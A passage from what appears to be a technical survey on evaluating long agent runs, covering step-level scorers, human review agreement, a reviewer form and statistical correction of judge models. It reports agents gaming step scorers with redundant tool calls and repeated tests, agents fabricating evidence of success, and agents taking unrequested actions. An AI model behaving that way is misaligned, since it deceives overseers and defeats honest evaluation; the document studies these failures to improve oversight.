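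On the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Even these runs were short compared with a day of work, since the average run in the benchmark has fewer than nine labelled steps.

Imperfect step labels can still help to choose among several attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues tested five scorers on GAIA tasks with eight attempts each. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only outcomes, and 64.2% of the time when it also used step labels to choose among the attempts it thought had succeeded. Judging from the percentages, there were only 53 tasks, so the gain was four tasks, but all five scorers improved. Three of the five did worse when they simply chose the attempt with the most positive steps than when they judged only outcomes, perhaps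 because a long run can contain many positive steps without succeeding.

The share of correct steps is also a misleading way to compare agents. The smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so made fewer later errors.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's step should get credit for bringing the goal closer, since many steps have no clear right or wrong. Their scorer learns two quantities. Promise is the chance of success after the action, Q(s,a). Progress is the change in that chance since the previous action:

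progress_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Progress equals the advantage if the environment always responds to an action the same way and the only reward comes at the end. If the environment's responses vary, progress also includes luck, as do the temporal differences described earlier.

The scorer produces a single number M for each step. During training, the program compares M with a label Q̂ and minimizes

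½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

where β, which is 1 in the experiments, sets the importance of progress. Suppose two successive steps have labels of 0.60 and 0.10. A scorer that predicts 0.70 and 0.20 is off by 0.10 each time, but it has the size of the drop exactly right, so the progress term is zero. A scorer that predicts 0.50 and 0.20 is also off by 0.10 each time, but it underestimates the drop and pays an additional penalty. With perfect predictions of promise, the progress term would be unnecessary.

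The labels come from 16 complete runs per task. The program passes outcomes back through the scorer's own predictions, much as SCALE does, so it needs no re-runs. On WebShop, generating labels from re-runs took 1.9 times as many tokens and produced a weaker scorer.

Xi and colleagues tested the scorers with beam search. The program keeps several partial runs, tries several next actions from each, and continues with the highest-scoring ones. This requires an environment that the program can copy, such as a simulated shop. The table shows success on WebShop with a 3-billion-parameter agent, where "8 × 8" means eight partial runs with eight possible actions each:

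| Scorer | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Promise only | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The wider search lowered success with both other scorers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent, success using the outcome model fell from 19.5% to 8.0%, while a similar agent without any search succeeded 30.5% of the time. A wider search gives the program more chances to find an action that the scorer overrates. AgentPRM avoided this decline on WebShop, but its advantage was much smaller on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, where it scored 89.8 in the widest search and the promise-only model scored 89.1. WebShop runs stopped after at most six rounds and runs on the other agent tasks after 20, so these results provide little evidence about long runs.

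### Progress advantage

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a scorer at all. They compare the probability that a trained model gives to an action with the probability that an earlier version, the reference model, gives to the same action. If π\* is the trained model and π_ref the reference, the score is

A\*(s,a) = β log[π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

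An action has a positive score if training made it more likely.

The formula follows from the way many developers train language models. They maximize reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the reference model. The best possible model under this objective gives each action the probability

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q\*(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

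β log[π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q\*(s,a) − β log Z(s)

The last term, β log Z(s), is the value of the state after subtracting the penalty, so the right-hand side is an advantage.

For example, suppose the lodging agent wrote a correct note half the time before training and 70% of the time afterwards. With β = 0.59, the correct note scores 0.59 × ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.20 and the wrong note scores 0.59 × ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.30. The difference is 0.50, which is also the difference between the 60% and 10% chances of success. The scores differ slightly from the +0.15 and −0.35 calculated earlier because this version of the value includes the penalty.

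This proof assumes that training reached the best possible model and that the reference is the exact model used in the penalty. Companies rarely publish intermediate models, so Oh and colleagues mostly used a published final model and its base version. The difference between the two may include the effects of other training. The scores also reflect whatever the developer rewarded in general training, which may not match what a particular user wants.

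#### Choosing runs and predicting success

In the main experiments, each agent made eight attempts at every task, and one was selected using progress advantage. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. For the single careful attempt, the model always output the most likely next token.

| Tasks | Average of eight | Single careful attempt | Chosen attempt | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
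| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Airline customer service | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Function calls | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| AgentDojo, office and travel tasks | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Average | 54.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

The best competing method averaged 55.8%. But the gains came from shopping and airline service. On the other two sets, one careful attempt would have done at least as well.

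Oh and colleagues also trained their own 7-billion-parameter version of AgentPRM. When they used it to choose among eight WebShop attempts, the chosen attempts succeeded on 33.0% of tasks, compared with 31.0% for the average attempt and 35.0% for progress advantage. This gain is much smaller than the one Xi and colleagues reported, although the two studies used different agents, software and search methods. With 100 tasks, differences of two points are not meaningful.

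The scores can also help predict whether a finished run succeeded. AUROC is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On airline tasks, progress advantage had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the agent, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge was better for three of the four agents. There were only 50 airline tasks, and for one agent the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96.

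These figures are favourable because the researchers tried 25 ways of combining the formula's token scores into scores for steps and runs, and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed combination for each use, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods at choosing attempts and second, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, at predicting success. However, the researchers chose the fixed combinations on the same tests.

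One experiment measured the effect of using the wrong reference by training a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle game, so that the true reference was known. With 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, selecting by the score from the true reference gave a successful attempt every time. Selecting by the score from a substitute base model improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points.

#### Finding the decisive step

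Oh and colleagues also tested the method on Who&When, treating the lowest-scoring step as the decisive one. On the long, hand-designed runs, it did almost as well as AgenTracer. This is a modest result, because in the DuoTrace tests AgenTracer found only about a fifth of the labelled steps on those runs.

The method needs only one pass through the log with each model, so it takes little compute. But the researchers kept at most the last 16,384 tokens of a log, so the method, like SOAP, can miss an early error in a long run.

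### When agents learn to please the scorer

An agent that trains on step scores learns to do whatever raises them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge model that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. The agent can earn this reward by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured the problem on agents that edit film trailers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 50 updates. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and automatic checks scored the results. Each step's credit was

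A = A_run + λA_step

where A_run is the GRPO credit and A_step compares the step's score with the scores at the same turn in other runs. With λ fixed at 0.5, the step scores at first improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent began to reason excessively and make redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

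Reducing λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented much of this. On Fine Cut, which involves adding sound and transitions, the final score was 0.293 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.239 for a fixed λ and 0.201 for outcomes alone. These tasks took more than 60 turns on average with outcome-only training, which is longer than the tasks in most training studies. But the test had only 26 Fine Cut tasks, and judge models supplied the entire outcome score. On the three shorter types of task, a fixed λ did worse than outcomes alone, and reducing it to zero helped by at most about 10%.

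In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar schedule for agents that score themselves. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress, which a program converts to +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Success is worth 1. With the assessments at full weight, a failed run with 20 favourable ones would earn 2 points, more than the 1.5 for a successful run with five. To limit this, the program gives the assessments no weight at the start of training, raises the weight to 1, and later lowers it back towards zero.

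A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks. Success rose to 91.4% when the agent also wrote assessments of how the task was going, without being rewarded for them, and to 96.9% when it was rewarded for them. Writing the assessments therefore accounted for nearly half of the improvement.

The form of the reward can also remove some incentives to cheat. If the reward is the change in a state's score, an agent that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and back earns +0.2 and −0.2, so going in circles gains nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* adds programmed checks for repeated or empty commands, and these checks can only subtract points. A logarithmic reward never exceeds zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total, although the agent might then learn to stop too soon. None of these rules helps if the agent can get the scorer to give a bad state a high score.

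Outcome-only training can also reward an agent that calls a search tool, ignores the results and guesses the right answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking individual tool calls as a remedy for reward hacking.

### Useful exploration and late errors

A scorer might also discourage exploration by penalizing steps that seem to lead away from the goal. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. A scorer that compares the current page with the target page would penalize this step, but one that correctly predicts the chance of success would not.

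Available measurements suggest that scorers are too lenient more often than too harsh. In AgentProcessBench, the models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely tended to mislabel neutral steps as positive. The trailer-editing agent also earned rising scores for redundant tool calls. Scorers sometimes invent a restriction and mark a correct step as wrong, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often.

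Errors that become visible only later are harder to deal with. In the retail tasks that Oh and colleagues studied, progress advantage gave successful and failed runs similar scores until near the end, while in the airline tasks the scores differed from the beginning. A scorer that detects failure only at the end can still help choose among complete attempts, but it cannot save much work by stopping a bad run early.

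Training on outcomes can help because the scorer learns which early steps tend to precede failure. In the lodging case, a scorer trained on many similar trips that failed might give a low score to any note in which the agent assumes what an unlabelled price covers.

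## What people can be asked about a long run, and how far they agree

Developers still need people to check whether a model's scores are right, and to judge work that no program can grade. A reviewer can give a verdict on a whole run, choose the better of two products or two short segments, identify the decisive step, or correct the agent while it works. These tasks can take from a few seconds to more than an hour, and people agree much more often on some than on others.

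### A verdict on the whole run

The reviewer reads the task and the log and decides whether the agent succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected such verdicts on agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers, to test how well judge models do the same job. Six graduate students in computer science first tried out the applications. Three of them then read each run independently, including every screenshot, and gave a verdict with written reasons. A run with a correct answer still counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked that answer in the environment.

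All three reviewers agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs, which means that pairs of reviewers agreed 83.3% of the time on average. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, similar to kappa. With only two possible verdicts, 83.3% agreement gives an ordinary alpha of at most 0.67, so the 0.797 depends heavily on the calibration.

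Two senior reviewers together examined each of the 282 runs on which the reviewers disagreed. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems and kept 1,019. When senior reviewers later re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially hard cases, they found 18 wrong verdicts.

All this took about 800 human hours, or 43 minutes per run. Each run was read three times, so a reading took at most 14 minutes on average, for runs of up to 100 steps.

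Verdicts like these are enough to estimate an agent's success rate or test a judge model, but they don't show where a failed run went wrong. They can also miss unwanted side effects. When the reviewers separately checked whether the agent had stayed within the task, they found minor unrequested actions, such as clicking on an advertisement, in 59 of 439 successful runs. In one further run, the agent completed the task but did something unrequested with a lasting effect, and the researchers removed that run as a safety concern.

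### A choice between two finished products

A reviewer who struggles to grade a report from 0 to 100 may still be able to say which of two reports is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of comparison for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Tasks in the full benchmark take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled products, one of which could be another professional's work. They ranked the products and wrote their reasons, but did not read the agents' logs.

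Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If the experts did every comparison separately, one model would take at least about 2,000 hours, though ranking several products in one sitting would reduce the total.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume all comparisons are equally hard, we would expect this much agreement if each expert chose the generally preferred product 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71). A majority of three such experts would choose it about 92% of the time. One expert's choice is therefore weak evidence about a single pair of products, but averages over hundreds of pairs can be quite precise.

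The written reasons also showed why each model lost, which preferences alone would not have done. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow the instructions. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to check the layout of its files, among other things, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

The experts may sometimes have recognised which model they were grading. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but did not disguise the models' style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

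Later studies use much the same procedure. For *GAMEGO* (2026), which trains agents to build video games, six experts played each pair of games from beginning to end without knowing which model had made them, then chose one or called a tie. In the comparisons between models, two reviewers agreed 82.5% of the time. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and their code. Each expert had two hours of training with five practice cases, then spent an average of 68 minutes on each pair, or about 45 hours in all.

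Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three human raters marked individual criteria as pass or fail, and pairs of raters gave the same answer 99.8% of the time, compared with the 57.6% expected by chance. These raters had written criteria for what mattered, whereas the experts in *GDPval* had to decide for themselves how to weigh, say, an arithmetic error against a confusing layout.

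#### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model converts a set of choices into one score per agent. If agents i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the chance that a reviewer prefers i's product is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Suppose reviewers prefer agent A's travel plans to agent B's in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B's to C's in 12 of 18. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so A's score is ln 3 = 1.10 above B's, and B's is ln 2 = 0.69 above C's. If we set C's score to 0, B has 0.69 and A has 1.79. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

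If reviewers do compare A with C, the three results will rarely match any single set of scores exactly. The program then finds the scores that make all the observed choices most probable, by maximizing the sum of ln P(winner beats loser) over every comparison. Twenty comparisons leave a wide margin of error. If A beats B in 15 of 20, the 95% interval for A's true win rate against B runs from about 52% to 89%.

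Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. One agent still comes first even if every plan exceeds the traveller's budget. The model also assumes that a single scale can describe quality. Reviewers might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for layout and C to A for brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. This is a practical risk, because in *GDPval* GPT-5 did best on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance.

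### A choice between short segments

Comparing two short pieces of a run takes far less time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. People chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

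The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards that a model predicts for its individual steps:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(Σ r₁) / (e^(Σ r₁) + e^(Σ r₂))

If the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 in one clip and 0.5 in the other, people should choose the first 67% of the time. When people choose differently, the program adjusts the predictions. It therefore learns a score for every step, although people only compare whole clips. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain formula treats a careless choice between two clips with very different totals as almost impossible.

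A reviewer can understand a second of robot movement on its own, but may not understand five steps from a day of office work. Suppose a reviewer compares the lodging agent's notes at steps 73 to 77 with a version that gives the same prices per night. Without the pricing rule, the reviewer has no reason to prefer the correct version, and might prefer the wrong one because it leaves more money for meals. Comparing segments works for qualities visible in the segment itself, such as whether an agent repeats a failed command, but reveals little about whether the segment helped the run succeed.

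*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) dealt with the missing context by dividing the task. A model summarised short passages of a book, then combined the summaries of neighbouring passages, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each small summary against the text it came from, so they could supervise the model without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

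An evaluator could divide an agent's log in the same way, but a reviewer at a higher level has to trust the summaries from lower levels. In the lodging case, the summary of an early stage might record that the agent found a flat costing $317 for two nights. This would match the agent's notes, but everyone who used the summary to judge the later stages would repeat the mistake in the notes.

### The decisive step, with a reason

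For LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues asked 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science to find the decisive step. Each annotator saw the task, the complete log and the evaluator's result, then named a step and a responsible role and gave a reason based on evidence in the log. To help them navigate the log, they also had model-written summaries of what had happened, which included no judgment about the cause. Annotating a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,343 annotations in the main stage represent about 670 to 900 hours of work.

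The annotators first practised on 100 runs, which the researchers used to improve how they searched the logs and recorded evidence. The definition of the decisive step stayed the same. In the main stage, two or three people annotated 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of labels to compare:

| Pairs of labels | Same role | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
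| Practice stage (296) | 53.7% | 24.7% | 13.2% | 15.5% | 46.6% |
| Main stage (310) | 66.1% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| Main stage, same role only (205) | 100% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |

The practice may have helped, but the two stages used different runs, so the main-stage runs may also have been easier.

Most pairs of annotators either chose the same step or chose steps far apart. When they disagreed, they seem to have blamed different errors more often than they disagreed about where the same error began. Otherwise, many more pairs would have chosen steps within five of each other. When two annotators named different roles, the median distance between their chosen steps was 42 steps.

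Two experts settled the disagreements by reading the logs and the annotators' written reasons. Without those reasons, they would have had only two numbers to choose between. The experts also reviewed the runs that only one person had annotated. The team excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. The remaining labels are still interpretations of the logs, since this process doesn't test whether the labelled cause produced the outcome.

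#### Clearer definitions or a shared starting point?

In LongRCA Bench, 40.3% agreement on the step corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4, because two people would rarely choose the same step by chance. Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement for their command-line runs, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label.

Differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap. The command-line runs were much shorter, and each had a single agent, so annotators could not disagree about which agent was responsible. Some of the command-line labels, such as the type of error, also had only a few possible answers. When LongRCA annotators named the same role, they also chose the same step 59% of the time, which is closer to the command-line figures. But this figure is probably inflated, because annotators are likely to have agreed on the role more often in the easier runs.

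The procedures differed too. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted all the command-line labels with supporting evidence, then two people independently checked each draft against the complete run and decided on the final labels. Because both started from the same draft, they could agree often even if many drafts were wrong. For example, if each kept the draft's answer in 90% of runs, independently of the other, they would agree in at least 81% of runs.

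The draft probably explains a good part of the difference. LongRCA annotators often blamed different errors, and a draft would have pointed both of them to the same one. That would raise agreement whether the draft made the labels more accurate, by finding an error that one reader would have missed, or less accurate, by making a plausible mistake.

Little direct evidence shows how strong the effect is. When Fan and colleagues had a new group label steps without seeing models' suggestions, the group matched the original labels 84.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. That suggests a modest effect, but those runs were short and each step had only three possible labels. A better test would give some reviewers no draft and others a draft that had been deliberately written to name a wrong step. If the second group chose that step more often than the first,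 the draft would be influencing them.

Reviewers can also agree because they know the outcome. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) told reviewers the outcome before asking them to choose between two options in long tasks, and 170 of 172 clear choices matched the label. Such a result can confirm that a label fits the outcome, but not that people could have made the same choice in advance.

A final label creates a similar problem if the person who sets it has seen the earlier answers. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, a third annotator reads the first two annotators' scores and reasons before setting the reference grade. The study therefore reports how well the first two agree with each other separately from how well each agrees with the reference. An evaluator who wants to use a model's draft could likewise collect the reviewer's own answer first, then show the draft and record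 any change.

### A correction during the run

A person watching the agent can stop it, reject an action or correct it with a new instruction. Writing the correction may take only seconds, but somebody has to be watching at the right moment. A correction is unusually specific feedback because it names an alternative action, and an evaluator can test that action by re-running the agent from that point with and without the correction. If a run succeeds after a correction, the evaluator can't credit the success to the agent alone.

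The time of a correction shows when the person noticed a problem, which may be long after the decisive step. Knowing the requirements helps people and programs notice problems sooner. The monitoring model that Zhao and colleagues tested recognised 18.2% of failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

The absence of a correction is even harder to interpret. Some developers in a METR study described below said they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so a harness that treated their silence as approval would record approval of steps that nobody had read.

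### What people say about their own experience

Another way to evaluate an agent is to ask its users whether it helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such answers are. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed.

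For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means the developers thought they had finished in 80 minutes when they had needed 119. The measured times were self-reported too, since each developer recorded how long every task took. So they could apparently keep track of the time they spent. They went wrong in comparing it with how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

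People can overestimate or underestimate how much an AI assistant helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which developers programmed a simple web server. Those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. An evaluator therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

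In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% less for the new participants (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, by more than the raw figures show.

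The follow-up also shows that working time has become harder to report, because developers who supervise several agents at once, or answer e-mails while one works, have no obvious way to divide their time among the tasks.

Asking about value instead of time avoids that problem, but people still have to imagine what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers this question between February and April 2026. On its *Featured Research* page, METR reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times as much value and warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Estimates from logs are also uncertain. METR (2026) used logs to estimate how much time seven of its staff had saved on tasks they did with a coding agent, and the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards these factors as a soft upper bound, because people who save that much time on some tasks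 do not produce that much more value overall.

Engineers can be satisfied with an AI assistant even if they report saving little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with their assistant, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Across the studies in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the largest gains come from self-reports and vendors, and the smallest from independent measurements.

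### A one-page form for a day-long run

These results suggest asking reviewers what they can see in the work and the log, and treating their opinions about what would have happened otherwise as guesses to be tested. To fill in the form below, the reviewer needs the original task, the essential requirements, any rules that apply, the finished product and the log. The reviewer should not see the agent's name or a model's diagnosis. The last column gives invented answers for the lodging case.

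| Field | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met | Does the product do what the client asked: yes, no or cannot tell? What did you check? | No. Added the fares to two nights at the listed price. |
| Essential faults | Is each essential requirement met, not met or unchecked? Is there any other fault or side effect that the client could not accept? | Budget not met: $1,230 before meals, against a limit of $1,200. |
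| Earliest fault and evidence | Which step first introduced the fault? What shows that it was wrong? Was the error already in the agent's instructions? Is there a second candidate? | Step 73 treats a nightly price as a two-night total, contrary to the pricing rule. Not in the instructions. Second candidate: step 74. |
| Could it have been repaired? | At which later step could one different action have repaired it, and what action? "Don't know" is allowed. | Step 83: check what the price covers before recommending a flat. |
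| Confidence | How likely is another careful reviewer to give the same answer about the goal? About the step? | Goal 95%, step 50%. |

People agree fairly well on whether a whole run met its goal, as *OSReward* shows. The reviewer has to say what they checked, because agents sometimes fabricate evidence of success, as they did in the command-line runs. For the same reason, the form should hide the agent's closing message until the reviewer has examined the product.

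**Essential faults.** The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* supports asking about each requirement separately. The open question covers anything the list of requirements leaves out, such as the unrequested actions in successful *OSReward* runs. It can also prompt comments like the one that led to the formatting fix in *GDPval*. If the goal is met and there are no essential faults, the reviewer can stop here.

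The LongRCA results support asking people for a second candidate for the earliest fault, rather than a range of steps. Counting any two answers within five steps as a match would raise agreement only from 40.3% to 50.3%, because people who disagree usually choose steps much farther apart. The question about instructions addresses disagreements over which agent was responsible, and a third person can use the evidence to settle the rest.

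This field will take the most time. At the LongRCA annotators' pace of about 156 steps in 35 minutes, reading a 1,000-step log would take almost four hours. The reviewer can save time by starting from the fault in the product and searching backwards for the figure or decision that produced it, using a factual summary to navigate the log.

**Could it have been repaired?** Answers to this question are the least reliable, because people have to judge something that did not happen, and the METR trial shows how badly experienced people can do that even for their own work. The question is still worth including because the answer describes a specific action, which a developer with a saved state can test by re-running from that step.

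**Confidence.** None of the studies above shows that confident reviewers are right more often. On the form, reviewers therefore predict how likely a second reviewer is to agree with them, and the evaluator can check these predictions by having some runs reviewed twice. If reviewers who say 90% agree with the second reviewer only 60% of the time, the evaluator should stop using their confidence to decide which runs need another review. Reviewers give separate answers for the outcome and the step because they can be sure that the Fort Lauderdale trip is over budget and still hesitate between steps 73 and 74.

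## Making a limited number of human reviews cover many runs

The LongRCA Bench annotators took 35 minutes per run. At that pace, one person would need about 5,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to read 10,000 runs. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $290,000. Some runs take longer. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well judge models criticise agents, cites an earlier estimate of about two hours for one SWE-bench run.

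A judge model could read all 10,000 runs for about $16,000, at the $1.59 per log that Raj and colleagues paid, but nobody would know how often it was wrong. People could read 200 of the runs in about 117 hours, for $5,800. An evaluator can do both and use the people's verdicts to measure and correct the judge's errors.

### Correcting a judge model with a human sample

The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge gives a verdict on every run, and people review a random sample. Let Ŷ_i be the judge's verdict on run i and Y_i the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N runs in total and n reviewed runs, the estimated success rate is

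estimate = (1/N) Σ Ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − Ŷ_i)

The evaluator averages the judge's scores over all the runs, then adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score over the reviewed runs.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 runs. On 200 randomly chosen runs, it passes 68%, while people pass 58%. The estimated human pass rate across all 10,000 runs is 70% + (58% − 68%) = 60%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 12% of the sampled runs and wrongly fails 2%. The differences then have a variance of 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the standard error is

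√(0.21/10,000 + 0.13/200) = 2.6 percentage points

where 0.21 is the variance of the judge's own verdicts. With the people's verdicts alone, it would be √(0.58 × 0.42/200) = 3.5 points. To reach 2.6 points without the judge, people would have to review about 360 runs.

The judge therefore saves about 160 human reviews, worth $4,700, but having it read the logs of all 10,000 runs costs $16,000 at $1.59 per log. An evaluator who only wants the overall success rate should have it read fewer. Reading 2,000 costs $3,200, and the standard error is still about 2.7 points. Reading all 10,000 makes sense if the judge is cheaper or if the evaluator also needs its verdicts for something else.

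#### Giving the judge less weight

The same estimate can be written as 58% + (70% − 68%). The judge passed 68% of runs in the sample and 70% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so the human reviewers' 58% goes up by two points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies this adjustment by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.76, the estimate is 59.5%, and the 200 reviews give about the precision of 400.

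If the judge's verdicts are nearly random, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human average. The original method lacks this protection, so a poor judge can make its estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Tuning can also fail when the human sample is very small. According to a result that Song and colleagues cite for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 reviews and 0.07 for 200.

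At best, the judge multiplies the value of each review by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ is 0.72 and the factor is 2.1. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, calculated the factor for real judges and found much smaller gains:

| Tasks | Correct verdicts come from | One success rate | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
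| Web tasks (AgentRewardBench) | Experts | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Tests | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Airline customer service | Final database | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Retail customer service | Final database | 1.16 | 1.07 |

On the software issues, 200 reviews would be worth about 226.

The gain is smaller when comparing two agents because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only a minority of tasks contribute to the difference. If r is the correlation between the agents' outcomes and r_ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two agents, the gain is multiplied by roughly (1 − r)/(1 − r_ε). With r = 0.6 and r_ε = 0.2, it halves.

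#### What makes the estimate wrong

The correction works only if the reviewed runs are typical of all the runs. If people review the runs that users complained about, they will find more false passes than usual, and the evaluator will subtract too much. In a test on house prices by Song and colleagues, every method, including the simple average of the labelled cases, gave biased results when the chance of having a label depended on the price.

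The evaluator must also avoid using the 200 runs to develop the judge. Someone who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the reviewers on those runs will underestimate the judge's errors on the rest.

The method estimates what people would have decided if they had read every run, so their errors carry over into the estimate. If reviewers wrongly pass one failed run in ten, a true success rate of 60% is measured as 64%. Reviewing more runs makes the evaluator more confident in that figure but doesn't correct it.

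The hardest errors to notice are those that human reviewers and the judge both make. Without TravelPlanner's pricing rule, both would probably approve the Fort Lauderdale budget. The difference between their verdicts would be zero, so the correction would leave the error in place.

#### Comparing a new version with an old one

A correction for a judge's errors that was measured on one version of an agent may not work for later versions. Li tested this with 35 coding agents that shared one harness. Three judges each read 250 software issues with the agents' patches and decided whether each patch solved the issue. Their median rates of accepting failed patches were between 40% and 66%.

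The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same issue. The average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failed patches was 0.82. In a follow-up with eight configurations of a different harness, it was 0.94. A better agent's failures may look more like successes, but Li did not establish the reason.

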